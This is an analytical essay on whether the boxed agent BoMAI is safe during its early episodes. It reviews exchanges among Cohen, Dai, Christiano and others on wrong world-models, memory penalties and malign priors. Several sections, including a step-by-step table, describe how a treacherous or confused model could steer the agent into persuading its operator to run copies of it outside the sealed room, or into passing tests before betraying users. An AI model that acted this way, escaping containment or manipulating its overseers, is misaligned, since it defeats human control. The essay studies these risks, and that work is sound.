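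Dai asked whether anyone could derive a concrete bound on how long BoMAI would take to become benign, and whether that time might be exponential. When Cohen asked what it might be exponential in, Dai said anything that would make the wait impractically long. Cohen had no bound, and the closest thing in the draft was an appendix on a subject he had not yet thought through carefully.

Dai also saw that a bound on the wait might not be enough, because the length of the wait would matter little in practice if a single bad episode could lead to disaster. Dai suggested that the designers needed either a guarantee that every episode was benign or a bound on the total loss.

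A proof that BoMAI would almost certainly be safe after, say, 10,000 episodes would help only if people could survive whatever happened in the first 10,000. A bound on total loss would allow some bad episodes but limit their combined damage. With a guarantee for every episode, no one would need to know when the agent's beliefs had converged.

Dai also asked whether the draft mentioned the assumption that nothing disastrous happens in the meantime. Cohen did not think it did, and thanked Dai for pointing this out. In the 2020 paper, he and his coauthors explicitly assume that nobody has tampered with the computer. This covers one kind of irreversible failure, but not, for example, an agent that persuades the operator to do something disastrous once outside the room.

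In a follow-up post, *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, Cohen conceded that his result doesn't guarantee that an agent is safe for its entire lifetime, but he thought such a guarantee would be very difficult to prove for any agent. He imagined an agent that correctly learns what people value from what it observes. Some sequence of observations would presumably convince even this agent that everyone would be better off dead, and there is a tiny chance that cosmic rays would flip exactly the bits in a computer's memory needed to produce that sequence. So the agent can't be safe for its entire lifetime with probability 1. It could still be asymptotically safe, because in the long run the proportion of flipped bits settles at a very low level that a competent learner should be able to handle.

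The cosmic ray example shows that designers should not demand a probability of exactly 1, but Dai had not asked for that. A proof that the lifetime probability of disaster was below one in a billion would satisfy nearly everyone, and cosmic rays don't rule out such a proof. Designers could also exclude cosmic rays by assuming that nothing alters the computer's memory, much as Cohen and colleagues already do for their limit theorem.

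Cohen ended the post by asking whether designers could aim for anything stronger than asymptotic safety. One reply was "Faster convergence?" Another suggested a bound like those in learning theory, under which the agent would, by time T, perform within ε of the best possible, except with a probability that shrinks as T grows. Its proposer doubted that such a bound was possible for fully general environments, which BoMAI is designed for. The bound also would not limit harm done before T.

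A third participant recommended delegative reinforcement learning, in which the agent lets a human advisor act whenever it is not confident that its own action is safe. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) had already described such a design. Supporters claim that it offers more than asymptotic safety, but under stronger assumptions about the environment and the advisor.

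### Whether "everything is conspiring" follows from the theorem

Eventual safety is evidence that the whole setup pushes toward safety from the start only if eventual safety would be less likely otherwise. In the odds form of Bayes' rule:

odds of C given E = odds of C × P(E | C) / P(E | not C)

C is the claim that everything pushes toward safety in every episode, and E is the fact that the agent eventually stops acting on any incentive to interfere outside. If Christiano is right, E is close to certain whether or not C is true, as long as no disaster comes first. The fraction is then about 1, so learning E hardly changes the odds of C.

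The actual theorem is somewhat stronger than E. It covers the agent's leading world-model, including its predictions about actions the agent never takes, and Christiano's argument alone does not establish that. But the extra strength comes from the penalty on memory, so it confirms only that this one feature works as intended, which the designers could already see from the prior.

The draft is an example of how different the early period can be from the limit. Its prior penalized a world-model for the computing time it used during episodes, but not for the time needed to construct the model beforehand. In the discussion under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Christiano showed how a model could exploit this.

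Suppose the intended model needs at least 10^15 computing steps, and each step multiplies its weight by 0.999. This penalty divides its weight by about e^(10^12). A rival model could work out its predictions for the first N episodes in advance, for every possible sequence of actions, and store them in a table. During the episodes, it would only have to look them up, so it would avoid most of the penalty. Its description would be longer than the intended model's by a few bits plus the bits needed to specify N.

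The penalty on computing time would start to matter only when specifying N took about 10^12 bits. This would take a very long time, because short programs can specify enormous numbers. Christiano estimated that N would have to exceed BB(10^12), where BB is the busy beaver function. This function gives the largest number that a program of a given length can produce, and it grows faster than any computable function.

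During all those episodes, the feature meant to make the agent safe would do nothing, yet the limit theorem would still be true. The draft containing this prior also contained the sentence about everything conspiring. Cohen accepted the criticism. He estimated a chance of about one in five that treacherous models would dominate under this prior, called that very high, and changed the prior.

The published prior closes this loophole. During an episode, a model can use a stored table only if the table fits on its short tape or in its internal states. The prior penalizes the tape, and the journal version also penalizes the states. Christiano's example therefore shows that a limit theorem can hold while the early behavior is nothing like the limit, but it is not evidence that the published design is unsafe.

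Christiano also argued more generally that if an algorithm becomes safe only because it eventually enters a very different regime, its behavior in the limit is a poor guide to its behavior before then. He was thinking of a regime in which the agent needs far too much computing power to be competitive. Cohen agreed in principle but did not think BoMAI's safety depended on such a shift.

The room, the one-episode horizon and the penalty on memory all work from the first episode and may well push toward safety even then. However, the published proof also needs the leading model to be accurate, which takes time.

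The designers' case for safety in the early period therefore rests mainly on what the agent learns when the door opens. This argument does not depend on the theorem, and it gives a specific reason why the agent might stop trying to influence the outside world early on.

### Where the two sides disagree

Cohen and Dai disagree about whether the agent will learn the important lessons early in the wait. Cohen expects it to learn about the door long before it can plan outside the room, whereas Dai wanted a bound before relying on that expectation. Even a long wait might be tolerable if the leading model's errors only made the agent incompetent, as Cohen's comparison with a self-driving car suggests. It would be much worse if a model could be wrong about the source of reward and still guide the agent well in everything else.

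The mentor could make the early period safer by repeatedly teaching the lesson about the door and by controlling the first episodes. But episodes the mentor controls do not show what would happen if the agent carried out its own plans, and the agent eventually has to choose its own actions.

The operators might accept a finite number of lapses in return for a safe agent later, provided people can recover from every one. But if a single lapse could do permanent harm, the operators might never reach the episodes that the theorem describes.

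## How long a wrong world-model can stay in the lead

The number of lapses the operators would have to survive depends partly on how quickly evidence can push a wrong world-model out of the lead. Evidence rarely removes a model completely, because under Bayes' rule a model's weight reaches zero only if the model assigned zero probability to something that then occurred. A model that assigned the operator's last reply a one-in-a-billion probability still keeps some weight.

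BoMAI plans only with the leading world-model, so a wrong model stops affecting the agent's own plans once another model overtakes it, even if the wrong one keeps 10 percent of the weight. The leftover weight affects only the exploration probability, which depends on all the models.

### The wait in bits

To compare a wrong model ν with the true model μ, divide one posterior weight by the other:

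w(ν | h) / w(μ | h) = [w(ν) / w(μ)] × [P_ν(h) / P_μ(h)]

The left side is the posterior odds. On the right, w(ν)/w(μ) is the prior odds, and P_ν(h)/P_μ(h) is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the history so far under ν divided by its probability under μ. As long as the posterior odds are above 1, ν ranks above μ.

It is easier to follow the odds in bits, where one bit is a factor of two. A model that starts with 1,024 times the weight of μ is 10 bits ahead. If it gives each episode's events half the probability that μ gives them, it loses one bit per episode and is level with μ after ten. In general:

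wait ≈ prior advantage in bits / bits of evidence per episode

Suppose the operator tosses a fair coin at every timestep and types in the result, and ν gives heads a probability of 0.75. Heads multiplies the likelihood ratio by 1.5, and tails by 0.5. On average, ν loses about 0.21 bits per toss, so a 20-bit advantage lasts for about 96 tosses. If ν instead gives heads a probability of 0.51, an error 25 times smaller, it loses only about 0.0003 bits per toss, and the same advantage lasts for about 69,000 tosses, about 700 times as long.

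Hutter explains that evidence builds up at a steady average rate like this when the observations are independent and follow the same probabilities at every step. BoMAI's observations come from a person who learns and changes, so evidence may arrive very unevenly. The false model that misled Learner B lost no bits for 999 episodes, then lost everything at once. A treacherous world-model would also lose nothing until it started predicting falsely.

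Such a model might also stay in the lead after its first false prediction. Suppose it starts 100 bits ahead of μ, and each time it predicts falsely, it gives the actual outcome about a millionth of the probability that μ gives it. Each false prediction would then shrink its lead by about 20 bits, so μ would catch up after about five. The model would fall behind after a single false prediction only if it had given the actual outcome zero probability or if its lead were small enough.

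Evidence never distinguishes between models that predict the same outcomes for the actions BoMAI takes. For example, the memory-cell model and the intended model make the same predictions as long as nobody tampers with the memory.

The total evidence against a wrong model can also be too small to overturn the prior. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, give an example with two models of a sequence that is all zeros. The true model predicts zeros forever and starts with one eighth of the weight, while the other model starts with the rest. The second model assigns probability 1/2 to a one at the first step, 1/4 at the second, 1/8 at the third, and so on. It starts about 2.8 bits ahead, and an endless run of zeros reduces that lead by only 1.8 bits in total. It therefore leads forever, although its predictions soon become almost perfect.

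### Why larger models might never lead

If β is small enough, world-models that use more memory than μ will probably never lead. This follows from Ville's inequality and is stronger than Cohen and colleagues' lemma. The inequality also bounds the risk that one does lead for any given β.

The derivation again combines all the larger models into a composite, whose prior weight W is the sum of their prior weights. One of these models can lead only if the likelihood ratio of the composite to μ has reached w(μ)/W.

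In the coin example, the likelihood ratio was equally likely to grow by half or to shrink by half, so its average after the next toss was the same as its current value. This is true of any rival to μ in a world that follows μ (or the average is lower, if the rival gives some probability to things that can't happen). If x is what happens next, then:

Σ P_μ(x | h) · [P_ν(x | h) / P_μ(x | h)] = Σ P_ν(x | h) = 1

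Here ν is the rival, and the sum runs over everything that could happen next. A quantity with this property is a martingale, and it behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. Ville's inequality implies that a gambler who starts with $1 and can't go into debt has at most a 1 percent chance of ever holding $100.

Poland and Hutter prove this for likelihood ratios with a short counting argument. They consider every history at which the ratio first reaches some number c. None of these histories is a continuation of another, so their probabilities under the rival add up to at most 1. Each history's probability under μ is at most 1/c times its probability under the rival, so the true probability that any of them occurs is at most 1/c.

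The likelihood ratio starts at 1, and c is w(μ)/W. This gives:

P(a model larger than μ ever leads) ≤ W / w(μ)

The bound holds no matter how the agent and the mentor choose their actions, because the action probabilities cancel out of the ratio. But it requires μ to be on the list of models.

A similar argument shows that early bad luck is unlikely to take away most of the true model's weight. If the rival is the weighted average of all the models, the inequality implies at most a 1 percent chance that μ's posterior weight ever falls below one hundredth of its prior weight. Cohen and colleagues prove a related result in the journal version, that the posterior weight on μ stays above some positive constant, but they don't say how large the constant is.

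If the Space Requirements Assumption also holds, the models to worry about in the early period are no larger than μ and still inaccurate.

### What a harsh penalty costs

The designers get this protection by choosing a small β, but a small β also gives the smaller models a greater advantage over μ.

Suppose the Turing machine that computes μ has a prior weight of 2^-1000, as a machine with a 1,000-bit description might. W/w(μ) is then about β × 2^1000. To get this ratio below 1 percent, the designers need a β of about 2^-1007, so each memory cell a model uses lowers its log prior weight by 1,007 bits. A model that uses 1,000 fewer cells than μ therefore starts about a million bits ahead. If that lead shrinks by 0.01 bits per episode, μ needs about 100 million episodes to catch up, which would take more than 11,000 years at one hour per episode.

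The table compares three values of β under the same assumptions:

| β | Bound on the chance that a larger model ever leads | Advantage of a model with 1,000 fewer cells than μ | Episodes until μ catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | none | 1,000 bits | 100,000 |
| 2^-1007 | 0.8 percent | 1,007,000 bits | 101 million |
| 2^-1020 | one in a million | 1,020,000 bits | 102 million |

A mild penalty keeps the wait fairly short, but the inequality then gives no protection against larger models. Once the penalty is harsh enough to give any protection, increasing that protection adds very little to the wait. Cutting the risk from about 1 percent to one in a million makes the wait only about 1 percent longer. Most of the wait is due to the small share of the machine that computes μ, which the designers can't change without knowing more about μ.

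These figures are only illustrative. They assume the smaller model loses evidence at a constant rate, arbitrarily set at 0.01 bits per episode. A model that lacks the memory to simulate the room properly might make much worse errors. If it lost 10 bits per episode, μ would catch up in about 100,000 episodes. The figures also ignore differences between the two machines' shares, but a few thousand bits either way would hardly matter next to a million.

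The calculation also leaves out all the other models, and a better approximation may take the lead long before μ does. For example, a model with 500 fewer cells than μ starts about 500,000 bits behind the smaller one. If its predictions were almost as good as μ's, it would take the lead after about 50 million episodes. BoMAI would probably go through a long series of leading models, each more accurate than the last, and it might predict well for most purposes long before μ took the lead.

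But a saving of 1,000 cells is tiny. Each cell holds one bit, so 1,000 cells hold only 125 bytes, and simulating a room with a person in it might take many billions of cells. A model that used a billion fewer cells than μ would start about a trillion bits ahead. Even with a lead of a million bits, a treacherous model could make about 50,000 false predictions at 20 bits each before μ caught up.

Participants in the discussion under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* noticed a similar trade-off in the 2019 draft, in which β penalized computing time. One asked about an extremely small β, under which the leading model might be a machine that copied random bits to its output. Cohen agreed that this would go on "for a long time". The same participant worried that a harsher penalty would make the agent go through more world-models before reaching the truth, giving bad ones more chances to lead. Cohen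 replied that the proof finds one β that works for all the models. In the published version, that answer holds for models larger than μ but does not help with smaller ones, which a harsh penalty favors.

Cohen also suggested a way to shorten the wait. Once the agent had seen enough data for human-level performance to be possible, the designers would exclude every model that used fewer than s computing steps per episode. They would then raise s gradually until the agent performed at a human level. In the published version, a minimum amount of memory might do the same by excluding models too small to be useful. But Cohen's argument that his suggestion was safe assumed that a bad model always takes longer to run than the corresponding good one, by at least some constant factor, and he said he needed to think about it more carefully.

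### The price of following one leader

For safety, BoMAI plans with a single model, which prevents bad models from combining their influence. But this rule weakens the guarantee on how many prediction errors BoMAI may make.

Poland and Hutter compare the two approaches. They take the squared differences between the predicted and the true probabilities at each step, and add up their expected values over the whole future. They prove these limits on the total:

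- For a weighted average of all the models, it is at most ln(1/w(μ)).
- For the leading model alone, it is at most 21/w(μ).

If μ has a prior weight of 2^-1000, the limit is about 693 for the weighted average and about 2 × 10^302 for the leading model. These limits imply that a probability should be off by more than 0.1 at no more than about 69,000 steps for the weighted average and about 2 × 10^304 steps for the leading model.

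These results apply to BoMAI if each episode counts as one step, because the agent keeps the same leading model for a whole episode. Unlike a passive predictor, BoMAI also chooses its own actions. In the journal version, Cohen and colleagues therefore imagine an outside observer who knows how BoMAI chooses its actions and predicts the entire exchange. The observer's leading model always corresponds to BoMAI's, so a theorem about predicting sequences applies to both.

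An example adapted from Hutter shows where the difference comes from. A learner has 1,000 models with equal weights. Model n predicts n ones followed by zeros forever, and model 1,000 is true. If the learner always follows the lowest-numbered model that has not yet failed, it wrongly predicts a zero at the second step and moves on to model 2, which fails one step later. The learner makes 999 errors before it reaches the true model.

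A learner that takes a majority vote makes at most one error on the same sequence, because only one of the remaining models predicts a zero at each step, and the others outvote it until just two are left. More generally, each wrong majority vote eliminates models that held at least half of the remaining weight, which can't happen many times before only the true model is left. A learner that follows one model may have to discard the wrong models one at a time, and as many as 1/w(μ) models can start with at least as much weight as the true model μ, since the weights add up to one.

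The harsh penalty makes this worse. If μ uses a million cells and β is 2^-1007, the limit for the weighted average grows to about 700 million, and the limit for the leading model grows to a number with about 300 million digits.

These are only upper limits, so the actual number of errors could be much lower. Poland and Hutter show that the limit for a single model can't be much better in general, even when every model describes a biased coin. In their coin example, the errors become small quickly and then shrink slowly for a very long time, which they consider tolerable in practice. They worry more about examples like the sequence of ones, in which the errors can stay large for about 1/w(μ) steps. Other researchers have shown that, if the prior meets a further condition, the milder pattern always occurs when observations are independent and follow fixed probabilities. BoMAI's observations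 do not fit that description, so this result does not cover them.

### Why counting errors does not give a date

Even the small limit on total error for the weighted average would not establish when the errors stop. Poland and Hutter point out that the errors need not shrink steadily. An agent could predict almost perfectly for a million episodes and then make a serious error without the total exceeding the limit.

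The limits also apply only to predictions of the next step, whereas the Eventual Benignity Theorem requires a leading model that is accurate about the entire future. The false model that misled Learner B counts as making only one error, but under the theorem it is inaccurate from the beginning. Hutter shows that the limit grows in proportion to the number of steps the learner predicts ahead, so it is not finite for an unlimited future.

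For someone concerned about early harm, a limit on the number of errors could still be more useful than a date, because every false prediction that BoMAI tested would count toward the limit. But such a limit would not cap the number of lapses, because a non-benign model can lead for many episodes while correctly predicting everything that happens. During those episodes, the agent's plans may depend on events outside the room, and no error occurs until a plan has a result the model did not predict.

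### The lookup table and the changes to the prior

The 2019 draft shows how a prior can keep a wrong world-model in the lead for an extremely long time. The models in Christiano's lookup-table objection make the same predictions as the intended model until their tables run out, so no evidence can distinguish them before then. When one table runs out, a model with a longer table, which takes only a few more bits to describe, could take over. This could continue until a busy beaver number of episodes had passed.

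In the discussion under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen first proposed to penalize the time needed to produce a model's description as well. Each program that outputs the description would contribute:

2^(−length of the program) × β^(c × running time of the program)

The constant c sets the strength of the new penalty. A table that covers every possible sequence of actions grows exponentially with the number of episodes. With only two possible actions, ten timesteps per episode and ten episodes, it would have about 10^30 entries, so even a very small c would give it a large penalty. Cohen noted that a program could use a much smaller table if it could predict which actions BoMAI would take. The reply was that the program would also have to predict the randomness in the observations.

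The May 2019 revision of the paper used a different solution, basing a model's prior weight on the number of states in its Turing machine instead of the length of its description. Cohen said he made this change in response to Christiano's point. A large table stored in the machine would need many states. The version published in 2020 closed the loophole with the penalty on memory.

### A substitute for the true model

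Another concern in the 2019 discussion was that the true model, μ, might take far too long to run. An ordinary computer may need exponential time to simulate quantum physics exactly. A penalty on computing time could then make μ's prior weight so small that BoMAI would practically never collect enough evidence to adopt μ.

Cohen suggested, in an idea he labeled "shady", that the agent might not need the true model μ. If the designers allow only world-models that use at most k computing steps per timestep, one of these comes closest to the true probabilities. Cohen argued that this model's remaining errors would be effectively random to an agent with the same computing budget, so the model could replace μ in the proofs. The convergence episode i₀ would then come much sooner. The agent would be less intelligent in the limit, but Cohen thought it would be intelligent enough for practical purposes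 once the budget exceeded that of a human brain.

The published prior makes the original concern less serious. Given enough time, a classical computer can simulate a quantum one using a moderate amount of memory, and BoMAI's prior no longer penalizes time. But a substitute for μ could still be useful, because a model that uses much less memory than μ would start with much more weight.

As an explanation of why BoMAI might become useful fairly early, the suggestion is plausible. It fits the picture of a series of leading models that gradually improve. As a way to bring forward the date in the safety theorem, it has several gaps:

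- The martingale argument works because the observations really do follow μ's probabilities. If they only roughly follow those of the substitute, a rival's likelihood ratio can grow on average, and Ville's inequality no longer limits the chance that it takes the lead.
- Poland and Hutter note that, in general, the true model has to be on the list for their results to hold. Good predictions are still possible if some model on the list is close enough to the truth, but nobody has shown that a model with a limited budget would be that close.
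- Small errors that never fade away could keep the substitute from ever becoming ε-accurate, however good its predictions were in practice.
- An approximation would probably not match any real-world quantity exactly, as a benign model must, so the designers would need a looser definition and a reason to think that the best approximation met it.

Cohen wrote that even if the reasoning failed, BoMAI would be "useless, not dangerous" as long as the designers chose a safe value of β. Whether that is true depends on what the agent would do when its leading model is inaccurate.

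## Whether a leading wrong world-model would cause harm

Cohen expected a badly informed BoMAI to be useless rather than dangerous. That is true of some wrong world-models, but others could leave the agent competent enough to do damage, depending on what the model gets wrong.

### Crude, confused and treacherous models

A crude model leaves out too much for the agent to do anything well. The extreme case is a machine that copies random bits to its output. It predicts the same rewards whatever the agent prints, so every policy ties for best and BoMAI prints arbitrary text. A slightly better model might contain a single regularity, such as short answers earning more, and the agent would print short answers. It could not plan to influence what the operator does afterward, because the model contains nothing about the operator's later actions. Harm would come only by accident, if an operator acted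 on a bad answer.

A confused model wrongly ties reward to events outside the room, as the memory-cell model does. A commenter on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* suggested that BoMAI might try to have extra copies of itself run outside the room. Cohen agreed that one could construct a world-model with this consequence. In this "copy model", the reward for an episode is whatever a randomly chosen copy of the agent receives. An agent that planned with this model would try to influence the outside world, and its competence at doing so would depend on how accurate the rest of the model was.

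An agent with a treacherous model is as competent as the model's accurate predictions allow, until the model starts making false predictions to steer it. Another commenter distinguished this from a confused model, which gives BoMAI itself a bad incentive. A treacherous model contains a process with its own goal, and BoMAI serves that goal just by choosing the text the model rates highest.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems for agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes a treacherous turn as an "error" that can be "carefully placed to do the most damage". Ordinary errors, by contrast, occur in trivial and important episodes alike. Testing is a weak defense because a treacherous model can pass any number of tests.

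### One harmful episode, step by step

Suppose the copy model leads, and the operator gives one reward per episode. Only one copy has ever run each episode, so the copy model has predicted as well as the intended model. Its expected reward for an ordinary good answer is 0.8. But if 999 more copies later ran the same episode and each received a reward of 1, the expected reward of a randomly chosen copy would be 0.9998. BoMAI would therefore look for a text that gets the operator to set up those copies.

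| What happens | What the model must get right | Where BoMAI could have learned it |
|---|---|---|
| BoMAI settles on the plan | People outside can copy its program and replay the episode with full reward | Text that operators have typed about computers |
| It prints a persuasive text, such as a proposal to check its work by rerunning the session | How this operator reads and what the operator finds convincing | Every past episode |
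| The operator stays until the time limit and leaves convinced | Leaving early brings zeros, and the persuasion will last | Earlier exits, and what operators type when they return |
| The operator obtains computers, a copy of the program and colleagues' consent | Who controls the equipment and how colleagues will react | Only what operators happen to mention |
| The copies run and receive full reward | The technical details of the new setup | Only what operators happen to mention |

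BoMAI gets constant practice at the steps inside the room. It has much less evidence about the last two steps, and a mistake there would probably ruin the plan. But a ruined plan can still do harm. If the operator only got as far as starting a few copies on ordinary computers, those agents would be running without the sealed room that the case for BoMAI's safety depends on.

The lesson about the door does not prevent this plan, because the operator has no need to leave early. Cohen did not think that a commitment to give high rewards would be enough to prevent it either. One participant in the 2019 discussion compared an easy route to full reward to a safety valve, since an agent with such a route has no reason to attempt anything harder, except for an agent that prefers 99.99 percent certainty to 99.98 percent. BoMAI is such an agent, because it maximizes expected reward however small the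 difference.

The plan would not raise BoMAI's reward, because the operator would enter 0.8 as usual. The copy model gave that outcome a probability of only about one in 1,000, so it would lose about ten bits of its lead. But the operator would still leave with the text in mind, and a model with a large lead could stay ahead through several more such episodes.

Cohen and colleagues point out that BoMAI can affect the outside world only by making the operator its agent, "knowingly or unknowingly". This is their reply to a worry about blackmail, since an operator can defeat a threat by doing nothing outside. Doing nothing would also stop the copying plan, but a convinced operator has no reason to do nothing. Operators could adopt a rule never to act on anything they read in the room, but then the agent would be useless.

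Persuasion could also do harm under the intended model. Dai thought it more than 90 percent likely that, in long enough episodes, the best way to earn reward would be something like hypnosis, or talking the operator into a worldview that calls for generosity toward the AI. The operator might then spread that worldview. Cohen replied that surprising outcomes tend to happen only when something optimizes for them. That is reasonable for an agent that cares only about events in the room, but it does not apply to an agent with a wrong model, which does optimize for an outcome outside the room.

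### Whether the agent has to be confused to be dangerous

The copy model predicts operators as well as the intended model does and is wrong only about where the reward comes from. An agent acting on it could therefore be wrong about its reward without being bad at persuading people, so Cohen's argument that the agent would have to be confused to be dangerous is not reassuring.

The memory limit does not rule out such a combination. Suppose the true model, μ, needs a trillion cells to reproduce the room exactly. A rough model of the operator might need only a billion, and a rough model of the relevant parts of the outside world another ten billion. A confused model could contain both and still be far smaller than μ. The Space Requirements Assumption does not apply to it, because a rough model is not ε-accurate.

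A better defense compares the confused model with a simpler version of itself. If we remove the part about the outside world, so that reward is just the number the operator enters, the remaining model needs one billion cells instead of eleven billion. The two models make the same predictions until the agent acts on the difference between them. Even with a mild β of one half, the simpler model starts about ten billion bits ahead. Cohen used a similar idea when he compared each bad model with a "corresponding" good one built on the same coarse simulation. If every confused model has a simpler version like this, confused models will practically never lead, even while BoMAI's beliefs are still rough.

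Critics of the draft gave reasons to doubt that the twin always exists. One pointed out that BoMAI needs to understand the operator's mind, and that simulating what the operator does after leaving might help. If so, removing the simulation would make the model's predictions about the room worse. David Krueger, an AI researcher, added that operators think about the future while deciding how to respond, so an accurate model of an operator already contains a rough simulation of the outside world.

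Cohen granted that some of this simulation might be useful, but he expected that a shorter computation could always do the same job. He wanted to derive this from a general principle that the quickest way to simulate one possible future never includes simulating an incompatible one, but he could not find a way to formalize it. A critic suggested that the principle might fail in a fractal world where every detail of one future reappears inside another. These exchanges concerned computing time, but they also apply to memory, because the issue is still whether the outside simulation only uses extra resources without helping.

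Krueger's case may be less dangerous than it seems. If a world-model's picture of the future came from the operator's imagination, reward in that model would depend on the operator's thoughts. The agent would then have a reason to make the operator optimistic, which it can do inside the room, but no further reason to make the good outcome happen.

The twin argument is therefore a fairly strong reason to expect early leading models to be crude rather than confused. It depends on the assumption that simulating the outside world adds nothing to the model's predictions about the room, which is plausible in most cases but unproved. It also gives much less reason to rule out treacherous models, which can make false predictions without simulating the outside world during the episode.

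### Simulated agents inside simple programs

Nobody would write a treacherous model on purpose, but BoMAI's list contains every program of a certain kind. In 2016, Christiano argued that many of the simplest programs would be treacherous. His argument was about the Solomonoff prior, which halves a program's weight for each additional bit of its length. Mark Xu restated it in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020). In outline, it goes as follows:

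1. A very short program can simulate a universe with simple laws. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to a few rules, can already produce very rich patterns.
2. Some of these universes will eventually contain agents with preferences.
3. Some of the agents will realize that people elsewhere may be using their universe to make predictions.
4. They can then make their universe predict well for a while, so that it gains weight, and later change its output to influence the people who rely on it.

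Dai applied this idea to BoMAI in the discussion under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, and Cohen awarded Dai $120 for it, his largest prize for a comment. Dai expected the leading model to use shortcuts because an exact simulation of physics might be too slow for the draft's prior. A program that listed every shortcut for predicting a human would be long, but one containing an intelligent agent that could discover the shortcuts might be much shorter. Dai compared this to a robot on a planet without technology. The shortest program that gets the robot to another star is probably a general intelligence with that goal rather than a list of solutions to every problem it would face.

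Christiano made the same point with symbols. Suppose it takes n bits to specify the laws of physics and N bits, a much larger number, to write out a fast approximation. A program that only predicts has to include all N bits, while one that simulates scientists needs only about n, because the scientists can work out the approximation themselves.

Cohen's main reply compared two programs. Algorithm A predicts the operator. Algorithm B simulates agents who decide to run Algorithm A, runs it, and at some point betrays the user. B is slower because it does everything A does and more. Cohen also expected B to be longer, because "predict well" is a simpler instruction than "predict well, then betray".

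The critics doubted that B had to be much slower. Christiano suggested that a bug in the simulated physics could let the agents run their code directly on the underlying machine, at least on some machines. A program could also have the innermost loop of the prediction routine built in, which would save almost all of the lost time. Cohen answered that every built-in part makes the program longer, and that a program with everything built in would just be Algorithm A with a betrayal added.

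Dai argued that agents who want to take over other worlds would concentrate on worlds that they can take over and that are worth having. If ours is one of them, this focus makes their predictions about it better. The agents' goals already give them this focus, whereas a program that only predicts would need extra instructions to have it. Cohen agreed that the treacherous program might be shorter in this case, but again argued that it would be slower. He was 75 percent confident that simulating the evolution of life would make a program drastically slower, and 97 percent confident that running a routine inside a simulated world would take at least twice as long.

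### What changed when memory replaced time

The published prior does not penalize running time, so Cohen's argument from speed no longer works. It has no simple replacement, because a world-model can compute for any length of time between episodes, and even before the first one, using the endless tape. A simulated civilization could develop there, work out how to predict the operator, and leave a compact prediction program on the short tape. Its members would not need to be on the short tape during the episode. When the time came to betray BoMAI, they could leave a program that makes a false prediction, which might need no more cells than a program that makes a true one.

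If so, a treacherous model and a plain predictor that uses the same compact program would need equal amounts of tape. Their starting weights would differ only because of the machines that run them, including how many internal states those machines have. The dispute would then be about length again, and Cohen had already conceded that there might be exceptions there. The change of prior weakens Dai's original reason for expecting shortcuts, but a harsh β still favors any model that uses fewer tape cells.

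The simulated agents could not see the machine that runs their universe, so they would have to guess which of their actions change what is on the short tape. They also could not read the predictions the machine had already written. They might try many guesses at once, but it is far from clear that they would succeed.

The rule of following a single leading model works the same way under both priors. It stops treacherous models from combining their weight, as Cohen argued, but it also stops good models from doing so. Suppose 1,000 good models each have 0.09 percent of the weight, and one treacherous model has 1 percent. A weighted average would mostly follow the good models, which hold 90 percent between them, but BoMAI would plan with the treacherous model alone because it has the most weight of any single model.

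The wider debate about simulated agents is unresolved. *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index on the forum LessWrong, lists ten posts on the subject from 2018 to 2025. In one of them, *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), David Matolcsi says the argument doesn't depend on the Solomonoff prior and can be made more generally. If he is right, a new prior may not be enough to remove the problem.

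Cole Wyeth had been skeptical of Christiano's argument but took it more seriously in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025). The Solomonoff prior has no built-in assumption that its observations come from a computer making predictions rather than, say, the inside of a star, so an ordinary hypothesis needs extra bits to specify where in the universe the observations are made. Simulated agents who care only about influencing decision makers would look only at places with intelligent life, so a hypothesis containing them can leave out most of those bits.

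Wyeth also listed what the argument requires. The agents' universe has to be simple, and intelligent life has to evolve there fairly early. The agents have to care a great deal about influencing other universes and have enough computing power to run many simulations. Their hypothesis also loses weight as important moments pass without interference, although the threat could affect decisions for many years. Wyeth guessed that the prior is probably not malign in practice. That guess seems reasonable, but it concerns the Solomonoff prior, not BoMAI's.

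A commenter on Wyeth's post proposed considering only programs below a certain length and running time, which would still limit total prediction error. Another objected that this would not exclude programs with goals, which could wait as long as necessary before making one useful false prediction. The objector added that such a program could also make false predictions about actions the agent is unlikely to choose, and so never have to reveal itself. The objector was willing to consider paying $400 for a counterargument.

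### False low rewards for untried answers

In the discussion under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, a commenter described a world-model that predicts the correct reward for any answer the mentor might give. For other answers, it can predict any reward, as long as its prediction for the answer it rates highest is correct.

For example, suppose BoMAI can choose among three research proposals. The operator would give 0.9 to a sound and original one, 0.8 to one with a hidden danger, and 0.7 to the kind the mentor usually writes. The false model predicts 0 for the original proposal and the correct rewards for the other two. BoMAI prints the dangerous proposal and receives 0.8. When the mentor takes over, it writes its usual kind and receives 0.7. Both rewards match the model's predictions, and neither BoMAI nor the mentor ever tries the original proposal, so the model never loses weight relative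 to μ. The commenter thought such a model might plausibly lead forever.

Cohen replied that this was a family of models, one for each way of choosing which answer to favor. If the answer is favored for its effects on the outside world, the model's predicted rewards depend on outside events that the agent's actions cause, so the model is not benign. The draft's assumption about unnecessary computation excludes such a model. If the choice is unrelated to outside effects, the model is benign. The commenter had also suggested that the model could save computing time by immediately returning zero for unwanted answers. Cohen answered that only the computation for actions BoMAI takes counts. The commenter came to accept that the non-benign versions were like the memory-cell model.

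Under the published prior, Cohen's answer becomes the claim that every non-benign model of this kind needs more memory than μ. The memory penalty makes the commenter's shortcut less useful, because the short tape has a fixed size and skipping the simulation for some answers does not reduce the number of cells needed for the others.

However, the model could compute the outside effects between episodes and determine which kind of answer to favor before the agent acts. It would then need to store only a brief description of that kind of answer on the short tape. This might add very few cells, and the model could save some elsewhere by simulating untested reactions less accurately.

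Such a model also seems to meet the definition of benign, because its rewards depend on what the operator enters and on a choice made before the episode began, not on outside events that the current actions cause. The commenter raised a similar possibility during the exchange. BoMAI would then be unambitious in the technical sense, with no incentive to influence the outside world, but it would still print an answer that the process inside the model had selected for its effects on that world.

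This process is somewhat limited because the favored answer has to earn at least as much reward as anything the mentor would write, so it has to satisfy the operator. But a proposal that reads well and does damage when someone carries it out would still satisfy the operator.

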